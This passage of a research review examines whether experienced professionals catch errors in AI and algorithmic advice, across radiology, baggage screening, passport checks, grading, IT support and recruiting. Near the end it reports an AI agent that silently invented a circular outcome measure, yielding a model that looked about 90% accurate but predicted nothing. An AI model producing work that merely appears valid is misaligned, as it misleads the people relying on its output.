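*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested 42 intermediate and senior physicians and found no significant difference in how much the two groups benefited (p = 0.10). According to the paper, this doesn't show that they benefited equally, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. The study also excluded junior physicians, who would have made the most informative comparison.

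Some evidence suggests that junior doctors are easier to mislead. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites research in which non-specialists and junior trainees agreed more often with incorrect AI outputs. But seniority probably doesn't guarantee that a doctor will reject wrong advice, and neither does general knowledge of AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Sánchez also concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or ones with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

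### False alarms, missed cancers and trust

Studies may disagree partly because readers had to catch different kinds of mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested only false alarms. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, inexperienced readers were significantly more likely than moderately or very experienced readers to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was. Their average bias score on these suggestions was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

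Experience may help more with false alarms than with misses. A false alarm marks a particular spot, which an expert may recognise as harmless. When the tool misses a cancer, the reader has to find it without help and may search less carefully because nothing was marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed cancers. The readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which would give even experienced readers less chance to recognise them.

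This could also explain why senior hotline screeners showed no advantage when scores were too low, which is equivalent to a miss, but possibly showed a small advantage when scores were too high. This explanation is speculative, because reading a family's file is very different from searching an image.

Readers are also more likely to correct an error when it is obvious. In Kiani and colleagues' study, pathologists working without the model correctly classified 76% of poorly differentiated tumours, which are the hardest to classify. When they had the model's advice and it was wrong, they classified only 31% of these tumours correctly. On easier tumours, the figures were 92% and 65%. Each gap may be partly due to the model erring on slides that were hard for everyone.

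In Rainey and colleagues' study, both students and radiographers working alone did better on the examinations that the AI got wrong than on those it got right. The AI's errors therefore fell on images that people found relatively easy, which may be one reason its bad advice did less damage. In Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, six of the eight wrong suggestions were off by only one category, and even an expert might accept an adjacent category as reasonable.

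All these experiments contained far more errors than readers would normally meet. The share of wrong advice was 30% in the second part of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 27% in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' and 43% in Rainey and colleagues'. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on another mammography experiment with a 30% error rate. Its researchers acknowledge that this is far above the rate of a working system, and they urge caution about differences by experience because they had only six readers. Frequent errors can make readers wary, so veterans who had grown complacent with a reliable tool might do worse than veterans did in these experiments, which lasted a few sessions at most.

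But wrong alerts can be common in practice even when the tool is accurate. Kim and colleagues estimate that about 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. Suppose a program finds 90% of aneurysms and wrongly flags 10% of people without one. Among 1,000 people, it would produce 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones. A neuroradiologist who has dismissed dozens of such alerts has good reason to doubt the next one, but a resident may not yet know how often the alerts are wrong.

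Readers' trust in the program before they first saw an error also varied. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and Kim and colleagues first showed readers five correct alerts to encourage trust. Rainey and colleagues gave no such introduction, and their participants' trust fell during the study, from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers.

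A run of correct advice may affect newcomers more than veterans, because newcomers have less confidence in their own judgement. If so, part of the experience advantage in the mammogram experiment came from its first ten cases, where the advice was correct, and newcomers who saw an error on the first day might have resisted later errors better. Researchers could test this by starting some newcomers and some veterans with a wrong suggestion, and the others with a run of correct ones.

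## Experiments with baggage screeners, passport officers and teachers

Airport screeners, like radiologists, search images for something dangerous that is usually absent, and software now marks suspicious areas for both. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students who had never screened baggage. The screeners followed the tool more often than the students did, whereas in the medical experiments experienced readers tended to be better at resisting the tool's wrong advice.

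Participants viewed 265 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife, and had up to 20 seconds to decide whether each bag was OK. Half of each group worked alone. The other half had an aid that could warn them about a bag or put a red frame around a suspicious object, and they could switch it off. The aid was 75% reliable and always flagged bags that held a weapon. Its mistakes were false alarms on harmless bags and miscues, where it framed a harmless object although the bag held a weapon elsewhere. Participants knew only that the aid might sometimes fail.

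| | Screeners alone | Screeners with aid | Students alone | Students with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection score (d′) | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Weapons correctly located | 74% | 78% | 42% | 57% |
| Alerts followed | | 76% | | 58% |
| "No target" messages followed | | 96% | | 88% |

The detection score measures how well people separate bags with weapons from bags without, regardless of how readily they call a bag unsafe. Someone who guesses scores 0. The aid clearly helped the students but gave the screeners no measurable benefit. With 15 people in each column, the 95% confidence interval for the screeners' gain runs from about −0.2 to +0.3, so they may have gained a little, though probably less than the students' 0.34.

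The screeners had worked in baggage screening for only 16.5 months on average and 36 months at most. But all of them had passed through selection, training and certification, so the experiment mainly compares people with and without certified skill.

### Had the screeners learned how reliable the aid was?

Chavaillaz and colleagues point out that the screeners followed 76% of alerts, almost exactly the aid's reliability of 75%. They suggest that experts can estimate an aid's performance better than novices and therefore follow its correct recommendations most of the time. That would be a benefit of experience, but screeners who behaved very differently could also have followed 76% of alerts overall.

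Imagine 200 bags, 100 of them with a weapon. If the two kinds of mistake are equally common, an aid that is right about 75% of the bags will raise 125 alerts. In 75 cases it frames the weapon, in 25 it frames the wrong object in a bag that does hold a weapon, and in 25 the bag is harmless. Two imaginary screeners could both follow 76% of these alerts:

| | Screener A | Screener B |
|---|---|---|
| Bags called unsafe, of 100 alerts where there is a weapon | 95 | 76 |
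| Bags called unsafe, of 25 alerts where there is none | 0 | 19 |
| Share of all alerts followed | 76% | 76% |
| Correction | 95 points | 0 points |

Two screeners could follow an AI equally often even if one rejects every false alarm and the other decides at random when to override it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore separates how often people follow an AI from how well they can tell cases apart. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, warns that the rate of agreement with an AI doesn't show how its advice affected people when they were right or wrong.

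Chavaillaz and colleagues counted an alert as followed whenever the person called the bag unsafe, even if they had found a different object from the one in the frame. On that measure, someone who made no mistakes would follow 100 of the 125 alerts, so the rate an expert should aim for is 80%, not 75%.

People without expertise can also match their response rate to an alarm's reliability. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time while they worked on a demanding task. About 90% of them responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. This is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. When 75% of alarms are true, responding to a random 75% of them is right 62.5% of the time, while responding to all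 of them is right 75% of the time.

There is a simpler explanation for the gap between the screeners and the students, which is that the screeners were better at finding weapons. The people who worked without the aid make it possible to check this. Their average scores imply that screeners working alone called about 76% of the bags with weapons unsafe, and 6% of the harmless bags. For students, the figures were about 48% and 11%. From these we can estimate how often each group would have agreed with the aid if they had never seen its output:

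| | Agreement when working alone (estimated) | Agreement when using the aid (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners, alerts | 62% | 76% |
| Students, alerts | 40% | 58% |
| Screeners, "no target" messages | 94% | 96% |
| Students, "no target" messages | 89% | 88% |

Without the aid, the screeners would have agreed with its alerts more often than the students, by 22 percentage points. With the aid, the gap was 18 points. Seeing the alerts increased agreement by similar amounts in both groups, so the screeners' higher rate of agreement is not evidence that they knew more about the aid's reliability.

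The same method gives a rough estimate of how well each group rejected false alarms. With the aid, screeners judged about 84% of the bags containing weapons to be unsafe, and students about 67%. On the false alarms, students seem to have judged a little under a quarter of the bags unsafe. The estimate for screeners ranges from 25% to 44% depending on which published averages are used, partly because only some of them include three screeners who switched the aid off. Correction would then be about 45 points for students and between 40 and 60 for screeners, so experience may have given screeners a moderate advantage or none. Chavaillaz and colleagues could have settled this by reporting separately how often each group followed right and wrong alerts.

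The aid never missed a weapon, so overriding a "no target" message was always a mistake. The students did this about three times as often as the screeners. The experiment did not test whether experienced screeners are better at finding weapons that a tool has missed. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest this question for future work.

### Alerts that mark the wrong object

A later experiment by some of the same researchers did report right and wrong alerts separately. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 professional screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 99. The screeners had to find bombs, guns and knives in realistic colour images, with an aid that looked only for explosives. The aid marked 48 of the 64 bombs and raised 32 wrong alerts. For one group, all the wrong alerts were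 on harmless bags. For a second group, they were all miscues, which marked the wrong part of a bag that contained a gun or knife. A third group had half of each.

The screeners followed far more of the correct alerts than of the false ones. They also found 90% to 93% of the bombs, although the aid marked only 75%. Even if they accepted every correct alert, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs that the aid missed. So trained screeners can correct both kinds of error, at least when they know which errors to expect. Huegli and colleagues had told them the aid's hit rate and false alarm rate, explained the possible mistakes and given them 66 practice images with feedback.

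However, screeners in the two groups that had miscues still found fewer of the knives than those in the group that had none, by about 8 percentage points. The aid marked the wrong object in at most half of the images with knives, so the loss on the miscued images was probably larger. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a miscue may lead people to stop searching. A screener could examine the framed object, correctly decide that it isn't a bomb, and clear the bag without noticing the knife beside it. An organisation that checked only whether staff rejected the wrong alert would count this as a success.

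Huegli and colleagues did not compare screeners by experience and say that future studies should. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) had made such a comparison in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, but they measured the overall benefit of an aid, not resistance to its errors. Screeners with less than a year in the job detected many more bombs and bare explosives with the aid. Experienced screeners already detected bombs well, and the aid improved only their detection of bare explosives. The screeners came from two airports and differed by airport in both years of experience and familiarity with such aids, so the effects of task experience and tool experience are hard to separate.

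Hättenschwiler and colleagues also tested a setup in which screeners could not clear alerts, so every alert led to further checks of the bag. This detected more explosives than letting screeners clear alerts on screen, but caused slightly more false alarms. Screeners who could clear alerts must therefore have cleared some that were correct. Huegli and colleagues recommend that every alert lead to a further search of the bag, while screeners continue to look for anything the aid has missed.

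### Passport officers and face recognition software

Passport offices use face recognition software to catch people who apply for a second passport under a false name. The software compares the applicant's photograph with millions of others and displays the most similar faces, and an officer decides whether any of them is the applicant. Most of the faces belong to other people, so a large part of the officer's job is rejecting the software's errors.

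White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested Australian Passport Office staff with real passport photographs and the software they used at work. Each participant checked 180 lists of eight faces, with 18 seconds for each list. The researchers had inserted an older photograph of the applicant into half of the lists, and the other half showed only other people.

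| Group | People | Average years at the passport office | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | None | 48% |
| Facial reviewers | 24 | 8.2 | 48% |
| Facial examiners | 7 | 4.3 | 69% |

Reviewers are ordinary passport officers who check these lists alongside other work, after a little training. They did no better than people who had never done the job. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 percentage points worse to 8 points better, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one.

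The reviewers had served for between two months and 26 years. If anything, longer-serving reviewers did slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.25 between length of service and performance. With 24 reviewers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.2, so a strong benefit from long service is unlikely here too. The correlation was zero among the seven examiners, but that is too few people to show much.

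According to White and colleagues, officers check about 60 lists a day, or roughly 13,000 in a working year, so lack of practice can't explain these results. But fraud is rare (one estimate is 1 in 400 applications), and an officer who clears a fraudulent application will presumably seldom hear about it. Kahneman and Klein would expect officers to learn little from practice under these conditions.

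The software isn't the main cause either. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues had officers compare photographs with people standing in front of them, without an algorithm. The officers accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs. In further tests, they were no more accurate than students, and their accuracy was unrelated to length of experience or training. Software does make the task harder when it searches a database of millions, because it finds strangers who look very much like the applicant.

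### Years in post and trained skill

The examiners are specialists who investigate suspected fraud and spend much of the day comparing faces in detail. They had worked at the passport office for about half as long as the reviewers, although two had over 15 years of related experience elsewhere. They outperformed the reviewers by 21 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 7 to 35.

They did better mainly because they accepted fewer wrong faces. When all eight candidates were wrong, they rejected the whole list about 25 percentage points more often than the other groups. When the applicant was in the list, they picked the wrong person about 20 points less often, but were just as likely as the other groups to say the applicant wasn't there. Among the radiologists, too, the advantage of experience was clearest for false alarms.

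White and colleagues could not determine why the examiners were better. The examiners had more training, worked alongside other specialists, discussed cases and received feedback. They may also have had more talent to begin with. The office had no formal test for choosing examiners, but people who were good at comparing faces may have been more inclined to stay in the role.

Other research suggests that talent only partly explains examiners' skill. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared forensic examiners with "super-recognisers", people with exceptional natural ability, and found them equally accurate. The super-recognisers were fast, leaned towards saying that two photographs showed the same person, and made their mistakes with extreme confidence, while the examiners were slow and avoided false identifications. If examiners simply had a gift for faces, the two groups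 should have worked more similarly.

Short courses don't seem to produce this skill reliably. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp et al., 2019) found small improvements that were inconsistent from test to test. But *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy* (Towler, Keshwa et al., 2021) found that novices improved when taught to concentrate on the facial features that examiners find most useful, so at least some of what examiners know can be taught to beginners.

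For an organisation choosing reviewers, differences between individuals may matter more than professional experience. Accuracy among passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%, and length of service did not predict it. White and colleagues recommend testing people on the actual task and assigning it to those who do well.

This experiment did not test how officers respond to software that labels two faces as a match, as some systems do. Such labels influence people's decisions. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes work by Fysh and Bindemann, who found that people were more accurate when the software's decision was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the people who did best with a system's help tended to be those who were already good at matching faces on their own. This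 result supports testing people before giving them the job, but the participants were all novices, and the paper calls for similar research on professionals who use the technology at work.

### Teachers and marks labelled as an algorithm's

Finding a face or a bomb is difficult, so it is hard to know whether people who follow wrong advice are deferring to the tool or can't see the answer themselves. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, avoided this problem by making the right answer obvious. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, alongside a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers then gave their own mark.

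The suggested mark of 5 was always wrong. For about half of the teachers, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the rest, only one answer was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers also told teachers, at random, either that the mark came from a human colleague or that it came from an AI grader. They then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the suggested mark would be 3 points away.

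| Average distance from the fair mark | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested mark too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Suggested mark too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' final marks were further from the fair mark if they believed that an AI had given the original. The difference was 0.20 points (14%) in the simple averages and 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50) after adjustment for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from the adjusted difference. When the mark was too lenient, believing that it came from an AI made no significant difference, but the interval is wide, from about −0.6 to +0.4.

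The larger problem may be that teachers corrected both sources so little. Even when they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, their own marks were on average almost half as far from the fair mark as the suggestion was. The AI label made a moderate difference to this tendency. Some teachers may have had reasons to weight answers differently, but the label had similar effects when Goulas and colleagues moved the fair mark up or down by a point.

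Goulas et al. attribute more than half of the label's effect to teachers seeing a harsh AI grader as competent and responsible. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because teachers rated the grader only after they had chosen a mark, and on average they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's.

No teacher saw a correct suggestion, so the experiment can't measure whether teachers change wrong suggestions and keep correct ones. It measures whether they correct the same error less when they think a machine made it. If experience helps, the label should affect long-serving teachers less than others.

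### Age and teaching experience

Goulas and colleagues found that the effect of the label did not vary significantly with teachers' experience, which averaged about 20 years. The paper's summary describes deference to the AI as strongest among younger, highly educated and "tech-confident" teachers. Goulas and colleagues asked about age and teaching experience separately, so the result for younger teachers is not evidence that experience protects against an AI's errors.

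The table gives the effect of the AI label on harsh marks, in points on the ten-point scale.

| Teachers with a clear effect | Extra distance from the fair mark | Comparison group, with no significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Under 51 | 0.46 | 51 or older |
| Master's degree or doctorate | 0.44 | Bachelor's degree only |
| Humanities | 0.53 | Science, technology and mathematics |
| High technological literacy | 0.49 | Low technological literacy |

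The effect was 0.39 for men and 0.26 for women, a difference that was not significant. For lenient marks, the label had no significant effect in any of these groups.

These contrasts are weaker than they look. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about the differences between subgroups and note that the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including the one by age. If the effect was 0.30 overall and 0.46 among the younger half of teachers, it was probably about 0.14 among the older half, a difference of roughly 0.3 points. With 677 teachers in the harsh condition, the margin of error on that difference would be about 0.4.

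By the same arithmetic, the label could have affected long-serving teachers noticeably less than newer ones, or noticeably more, without the experiment detecting it. The sample also leaned towards older teachers, so it probably included few real beginners. The result therefore doesn't support the idea that experience protects teachers, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

Age may also reflect something other than teaching experience. Younger teachers may be more used to AI tools, which would fit the apparently stronger effect among teachers with high technological literacy. If so, familiarity with technology could make people less likely to correct its errors, even while practice at marking makes them better judges of students' work. This is only a possibility, because the intervals overlap.

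The same researchers have registered a trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025), that could measure correction directly. They plan to recruit about 1,500 teachers, give some no AI suggestions and the others a mix of accurate and inaccurate ones, and explore whether the results differ by experience. The registry entry, last updated in October 2025, lists no results.

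## Worker performance with algorithmic tools at different levels of experience

Employers who buy a tool to advise their staff mostly want to know how much more work the staff will get done, and studies of tools at work usually measure this. Like the radiologists' overall benefit from AI, the result mixes the effects of good and bad advice:

Gain from the tool = (share of advice that is right × improvement when it is right) − (share that is wrong × harm when it is wrong)

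The overall gain in workers' accuracy from a tool doesn't show how well they correct its errors. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time. Right advice raises novices' accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 30. Veterans already know more, so they gain only 4 points from right advice and lose only 6 from wrong advice. Overall, novices gain 6 points (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30) and veterans gain 3 (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6), even though wrong advice harms novices five times as much. Veterans could also gain more than novices without catching any errors, for example because they know which of the tool's suggestions they can carry out.

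### IT support workers and an automated tool

In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury argue that experience makes people better at judging advice but also more averse to accepting it. The national security professionals who discounted everyone's forecasts showed this aversion. Workers learn most in their first years, so their ability to judge advice soon levels off, while aversion is more common among experts. The gain from a tool should therefore rise with experience at first and then fall.

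A large Indian technology company tested this on its IT support staff, who handle colleagues' requests ("tickets") to reset a password or fix a security problem, for example. The company has more than 7,000 "runbooks", or step-by-step instructions for recurring problems, and finding the right one can take half an hour. The new tool compared the wording of a ticket with the runbooks and listed the most likely matches. The worker chose one, checked settings such as the server address, and let the software carry out the steps.

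The 153 participants had up to 15 years of IT experience and one hour of training on the tool. Each had four hours to resolve eight tickets. Most received four tickets to resolve by hand and slightly altered versions of the same four to resolve with the tool. The tool's top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but nobody told the participants this. They could also "release" a ticket, leaving it for someone to resolve by hand later.

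Overall, participants resolved 70% of tickets with the tool and 68% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table shows the tool's effect at each level of experience, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors. The last column counts only the first version of each ticket that a worker saw, in case people did better the second time.

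| Years of IT experience | Workers | Effect of the tool, all tickets | Effect of the tool, first versions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 45 | −21 (±9) | −29 (±11) |
| 4 to 6 | 44 | +16 (±10) | −1 (±18) |
| 7 to 9 | 26 | +20 (±11) | +21 (±16) |
| 10 or more | 38 | −5 (±10) | +5 (±13) |

Across all tickets, only the two groups with intermediate experience did significantly better with the tool. The least experienced workers did much worse with it, which surprised Allen and Choudhury.

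The evidence that gains rise with experience is stronger than the evidence that they later fall. Workers with seven to nine years of experience gained far more than the newest workers in both columns. They gained 25 points more than the most experienced workers across all tickets, but only 16 points more on first versions, with an interval from about −5 to +37. The gain for workers with four to six years of experience disappears on first versions. However, Allen and Choudhury also found a rise and fall when they looked only at mid-level staff, who all drew from the same pool of tickets.

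All the participants were between 23 and 35 years old, so "most experienced" is relative, and the study can't show what happens after 20 or 30 years in a job.

### How far the data separate ability from aversion

A rise followed by a fall fits the theory, but other combinations of causes could produce it too. The newest workers may have struggled to operate the tool, and the most experienced may have had less to gain because they already resolved more tickets by hand. To separate workers' ability from their aversion to the tool, researchers need to know what workers did when the tool was right and when it was wrong.

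Allen and Choudhury report this for all the workers together. Their percentages imply the following numbers for the 612 tickets that workers were supposed to resolve with the tool:

| | Top suggestion right | Top suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worker chose the right runbook | 465 | 22 |
| Worker did not | 87 | 38 |

Workers corrected for some of the algorithm's errors. They rejected its top suggestion at least 37% of the time when it was wrong and 16% of the time when it was right, a difference of at least 21 percentage points. But only 60 suggestions were wrong, between 10 and 18 for each level of experience. Allen and Choudhury did not compare how often the newest and the most experienced workers fixed a wrong suggestion, and with so few cases the margin of error would have been about 33 points.

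Differences in catching wrong suggestions also can't explain most of the pattern. The tool's effect varied by 41 points between groups, but if one group had fixed every wrong suggestion and another had fixed none, their success with the tool would have differed by only 10 points. Most of the variation must come from how well workers used correct suggestions. According to Allen and Choudhury, both the least and the most experienced workers tended to reject correct suggestions, usually by releasing the ticket.

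The newest and most experienced workers seem to have released tickets for different reasons. The newest workers released tickets that took their peers about nine minutes longer to resolve than the tickets they attempted. The tickets that the most experienced workers released took no longer than the rest, which suggests that they didn't release them because of difficulty. In interviews, newer workers said they hadn't known what to do with some tickets. Experienced workers said they wouldn't run a script "blindly" when they could see only a short label, because it might bring down a server and they would be held responsible.

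Allen and Choudhury treat the veterans' caution as algorithm aversion, but it could be sensible in their normal work. If the tool saved 30 minutes each time it was right, and it was right 90% of the time, running its suggestions unchecked would save time overall only if a wrong one lost less than 270 minutes on average. One crashed server could cause a far larger loss. In the experiment, though, a released ticket counted as a failure and the right runbook was always somewhere on the tool's list, so releasing a ticket never helped.

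The best evidence for ability comes from the tickets that workers attempted. Among these, more experienced workers did better with the tool, and performance did not decline among the most experienced. Part of this may be error correction, since the tool often couldn't fill in the right settings and workers had to fix them. Workers failed to resolve about 57 tickets even though they had chosen the right runbook. But workers' success on attempted tickets also depends on choosing a runbook and on which tickets they attempted. Allen and Choudhury call their analysis of the two forces exploratory.

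### Task practice and seniority in medical coding

Years of IT experience include both practice at the task and rising responsibility. Wang, Gao and Agarwal (2023), in *Friend or Foe?*, studied these separately among medical coders, who read patients' records and assign standard codes to them. They built an AI tool for coders at a publicly traded company and analysed its effects chart by chart. Coders who had done more of the task gained more from the AI, but senior coders gained less than junior ones.

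Wang, Gao and Agarwal attribute the smaller gain to senior coders' lower trust in the AI, not to seniority itself, and think the coders' broader responsibilities probably caused this lower trust. *Artificial Intelligence Will Not Put You Out of Work* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, adds that senior staff were more sensitive to the AI's imperfections. The veterans at the Indian company gave a similar reason when they said they were answerable for a crashed server.

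Sensitivity to a tool's imperfections could help or hurt correction. Senior coders might notice and fix more of the AI's wrong codes, or they might notice a few wrong codes and then distrust the right ones too, which is algorithm aversion in the narrow sense. Both responses would reduce the time the AI saves. If productivity means charts per hour, a coder who stops to correct a wrong code looks less productive than one who accepts it.

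Practice and seniority could also have offset each other at the Allegheny hotline, where the "senior" screeners had more of both than the juniors.

Another study, *Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work*, found that more experienced workers gained more from a tool. In a large randomised experiment at the grocery delivery company Instacart, a tool that helped shoppers locate products in a store improved efficiency by 3.29% and quality by 3.83%. These figures measure overall performance, so they don't show whether experienced shoppers were better at ignoring wrong directions.

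The Instacart experiment also separated experience from skill. The tool helped less skilled shoppers catch up with more skilled ones, but they needed experience to benefit fully. More experienced workers are not always more skilled on other platforms either. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a study of how workers use AI recommendations, the correlation between the number of jobs people had done and their earnings was only 0.55.

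### Recruiters with better and worse tools

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the tool. He hired 181 freelance recruiters, all with at least a year of experience, to decide which of 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew which applicants were good enough. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

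The researcher randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with one of three tools, and truthfully told those with a tool that it was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. All recruiters judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with their assigned tool, if they had one. After each of these 12 decisions, they learned whether it was correct. The results cover the last 32 applications, for which recruiters received no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

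The last two columns of the table estimate how often recruiters overrode right advice and wrong advice. These estimates are calculated from the rates of accuracy and of following advice, since a recruiter can be right only by following right advice or overriding wrong advice. With the weakest tool, for example, accuracy was about 22 points higher than the rate of following advice, so in every 100 decisions recruiters must have overridden wrong advice about 22 more times than they followed it. The tool was wrong in 25 of those decisions, so recruiters overrode it in nearly 24 of them and followed it in just over one.

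| Tool | Seconds per application | Followed the advice | Accuracy | Overrode right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | | 72% | | |
| About 75% accurate | 30 | 53% | 75% | 31% | 95% |
| About 85% accurate | 19 | 74% | 74% | 22% | 52% |
| Over 99% accurate | 19 | 85% | 85% | 15% | |

Recruiters with the 75% tool did slightly better than those with the 85% tool. The gap in simple accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.52). The gap was clearer on a ten-point scale that also accounts for recruiters' confidence in each decision (p = 0.06). Dell'Acqua argues that people with a good tool "fall asleep at the wheel". Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool.

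Ethan Mollick, summarizing Dell'Acqua's experiment, wrote that recruiters with a high-quality AI did worse than those with none. In Dell'Acqua's results, they did about 2 points better, although the difference was not significant. They would have done another 11 points better by accepting every recommendation. The AI was 85% accurate, but recruiters overrode it in about 26 of every 100 decisions, and about 18 of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

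Recruiters may have appeared far better at correcting the weaker (75%) tool, by 64 points compared with 30, because its mistakes were easier to spot. The two tools came from different algorithms, so they probably made different mistakes. If recruiters had ignored the weaker tool and been right 72% of the time, whatever it recommended, they would have agreed with it in about 61% of cases. Recruiters who could see its advice agreed in only 53%, which suggests that its mistakes fell on applications that people found easy. Much of the tool's benefit may therefore have come from people reading applications for longer, not from its advice.

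### Experienced recruiters

Dell'Acqua concludes that almost all of the weaker tool's benefit came from more experienced recruiters. He classed recruiters as experienced if they agreed, after the task, that they had considerable recruiting experience. By this measure, 113 of the 162 recruiters in the analysis were experienced. The table gives each tool's effect on accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no tool.

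| Tool | Experienced recruiters | Less experienced recruiters | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 75% accurate | +3.1 | +0.4 | +2.7 (−3 to +9) |
| About 85% accurate | +1.0 | +2.5 | −1.5 (−10 to +7) |
| Over 99% accurate | +10.9 | +16.8 | −5.9 (−13 to +2) |

Dell'Acqua's claim is stronger than these results support, because all of the intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, include zero. Each tool had only about 12 less-experienced recruiters, too few to detect a moderate difference.

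If the pattern is real, it could be because experienced people override all advice more often, which would help when a tool makes many mistakes and hurt when it makes almost none. With the most accurate tool, nearly every override was an error, and experienced recruiters overrode it about 16% of the time, compared with about 13% for the others. But experienced recruiters could also have been better at recognising the 75% tool's mistakes. Dell'Acqua could separate these explanations by reporting how often each group followed each tool, which would allow the same calculation as for recruiters as a whole.

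The results for experience with AI tools look similar. Recruiters who said they had used AI advice in recruiting before gained 4.6 points from the 75% tool, compared with 1.9 for the others, but chance could explain this difference too.

Dell'Acqua also writes that recruiters with the weaker tool learned to work with it and improved. Their accuracy rose from about 74% in the first half of the 32 applications to about 77% in the second. But recruiters without AI improved about as much, so the gain may have come from practice at the task rather than learning to use the tool. Those with the weaker tool did become quicker, going from about 12 seconds longer per application than recruiters without AI to about 8 seconds longer. They may also have learned something during the earlier applications, when they received feedback.

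### Noticing a flaw in an AI agent's work

Newer AI agents can carry out a whole analysis, so a reviewer may have to find a flaw in work that looks finished. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, asked 20 professionals at a large technology company to work with an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, a limitation noted in the instructions.

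Without guidance, the agent made up a substitute measure of whether employees left, calculated it from their other data, and then used the same data to predict it. The resulting model appeared to be about 90% accurate but was no use for predicting who would leave. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 had a model with this flaw.

Ma and colleagues classed eight of the 20 participants as experts, based on self-rated experience and confidence in data science. Two experts realised that their model was circular, and none of the 12 novices did. This is weak evidence that experience helps, because if expertise made no difference, the two who noticed would both be experts about 15% of the time.

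Novices would have scored higher than experts on a measure of output. Half of the novices finished a working analysis with example results, compared with two of the eight experts. Participants who understood their work well completed less than half as much of the task as the others, apparently because they spent time exploring the data and questioning the agent's choices. The original assignment, a test for job applicants, allowed several days, and with that much time experts might have both understood their work and finished the task.

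Unlike the senior medical coders, people with more expertise in this study tended to report more trust in AI (correlation of 0.51). This may be partly because the measure of expertise included how often people used AI for data work.

Three of the eight experts could not answer any of the questions about how their own analysis worked. One of them, a data scientist with more than ten years in the role, handed the whole job to several AI agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

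## What hotline staff say and do when they disagree with a score

The Allegheny records show that staff investigated more often when a score was too low. They don't show whether anyone noticed the error, what screeners checked, or how they settled disagreements with supervisors. To find out, researchers have interviewed staff, watched them work and transcribed their discussions.

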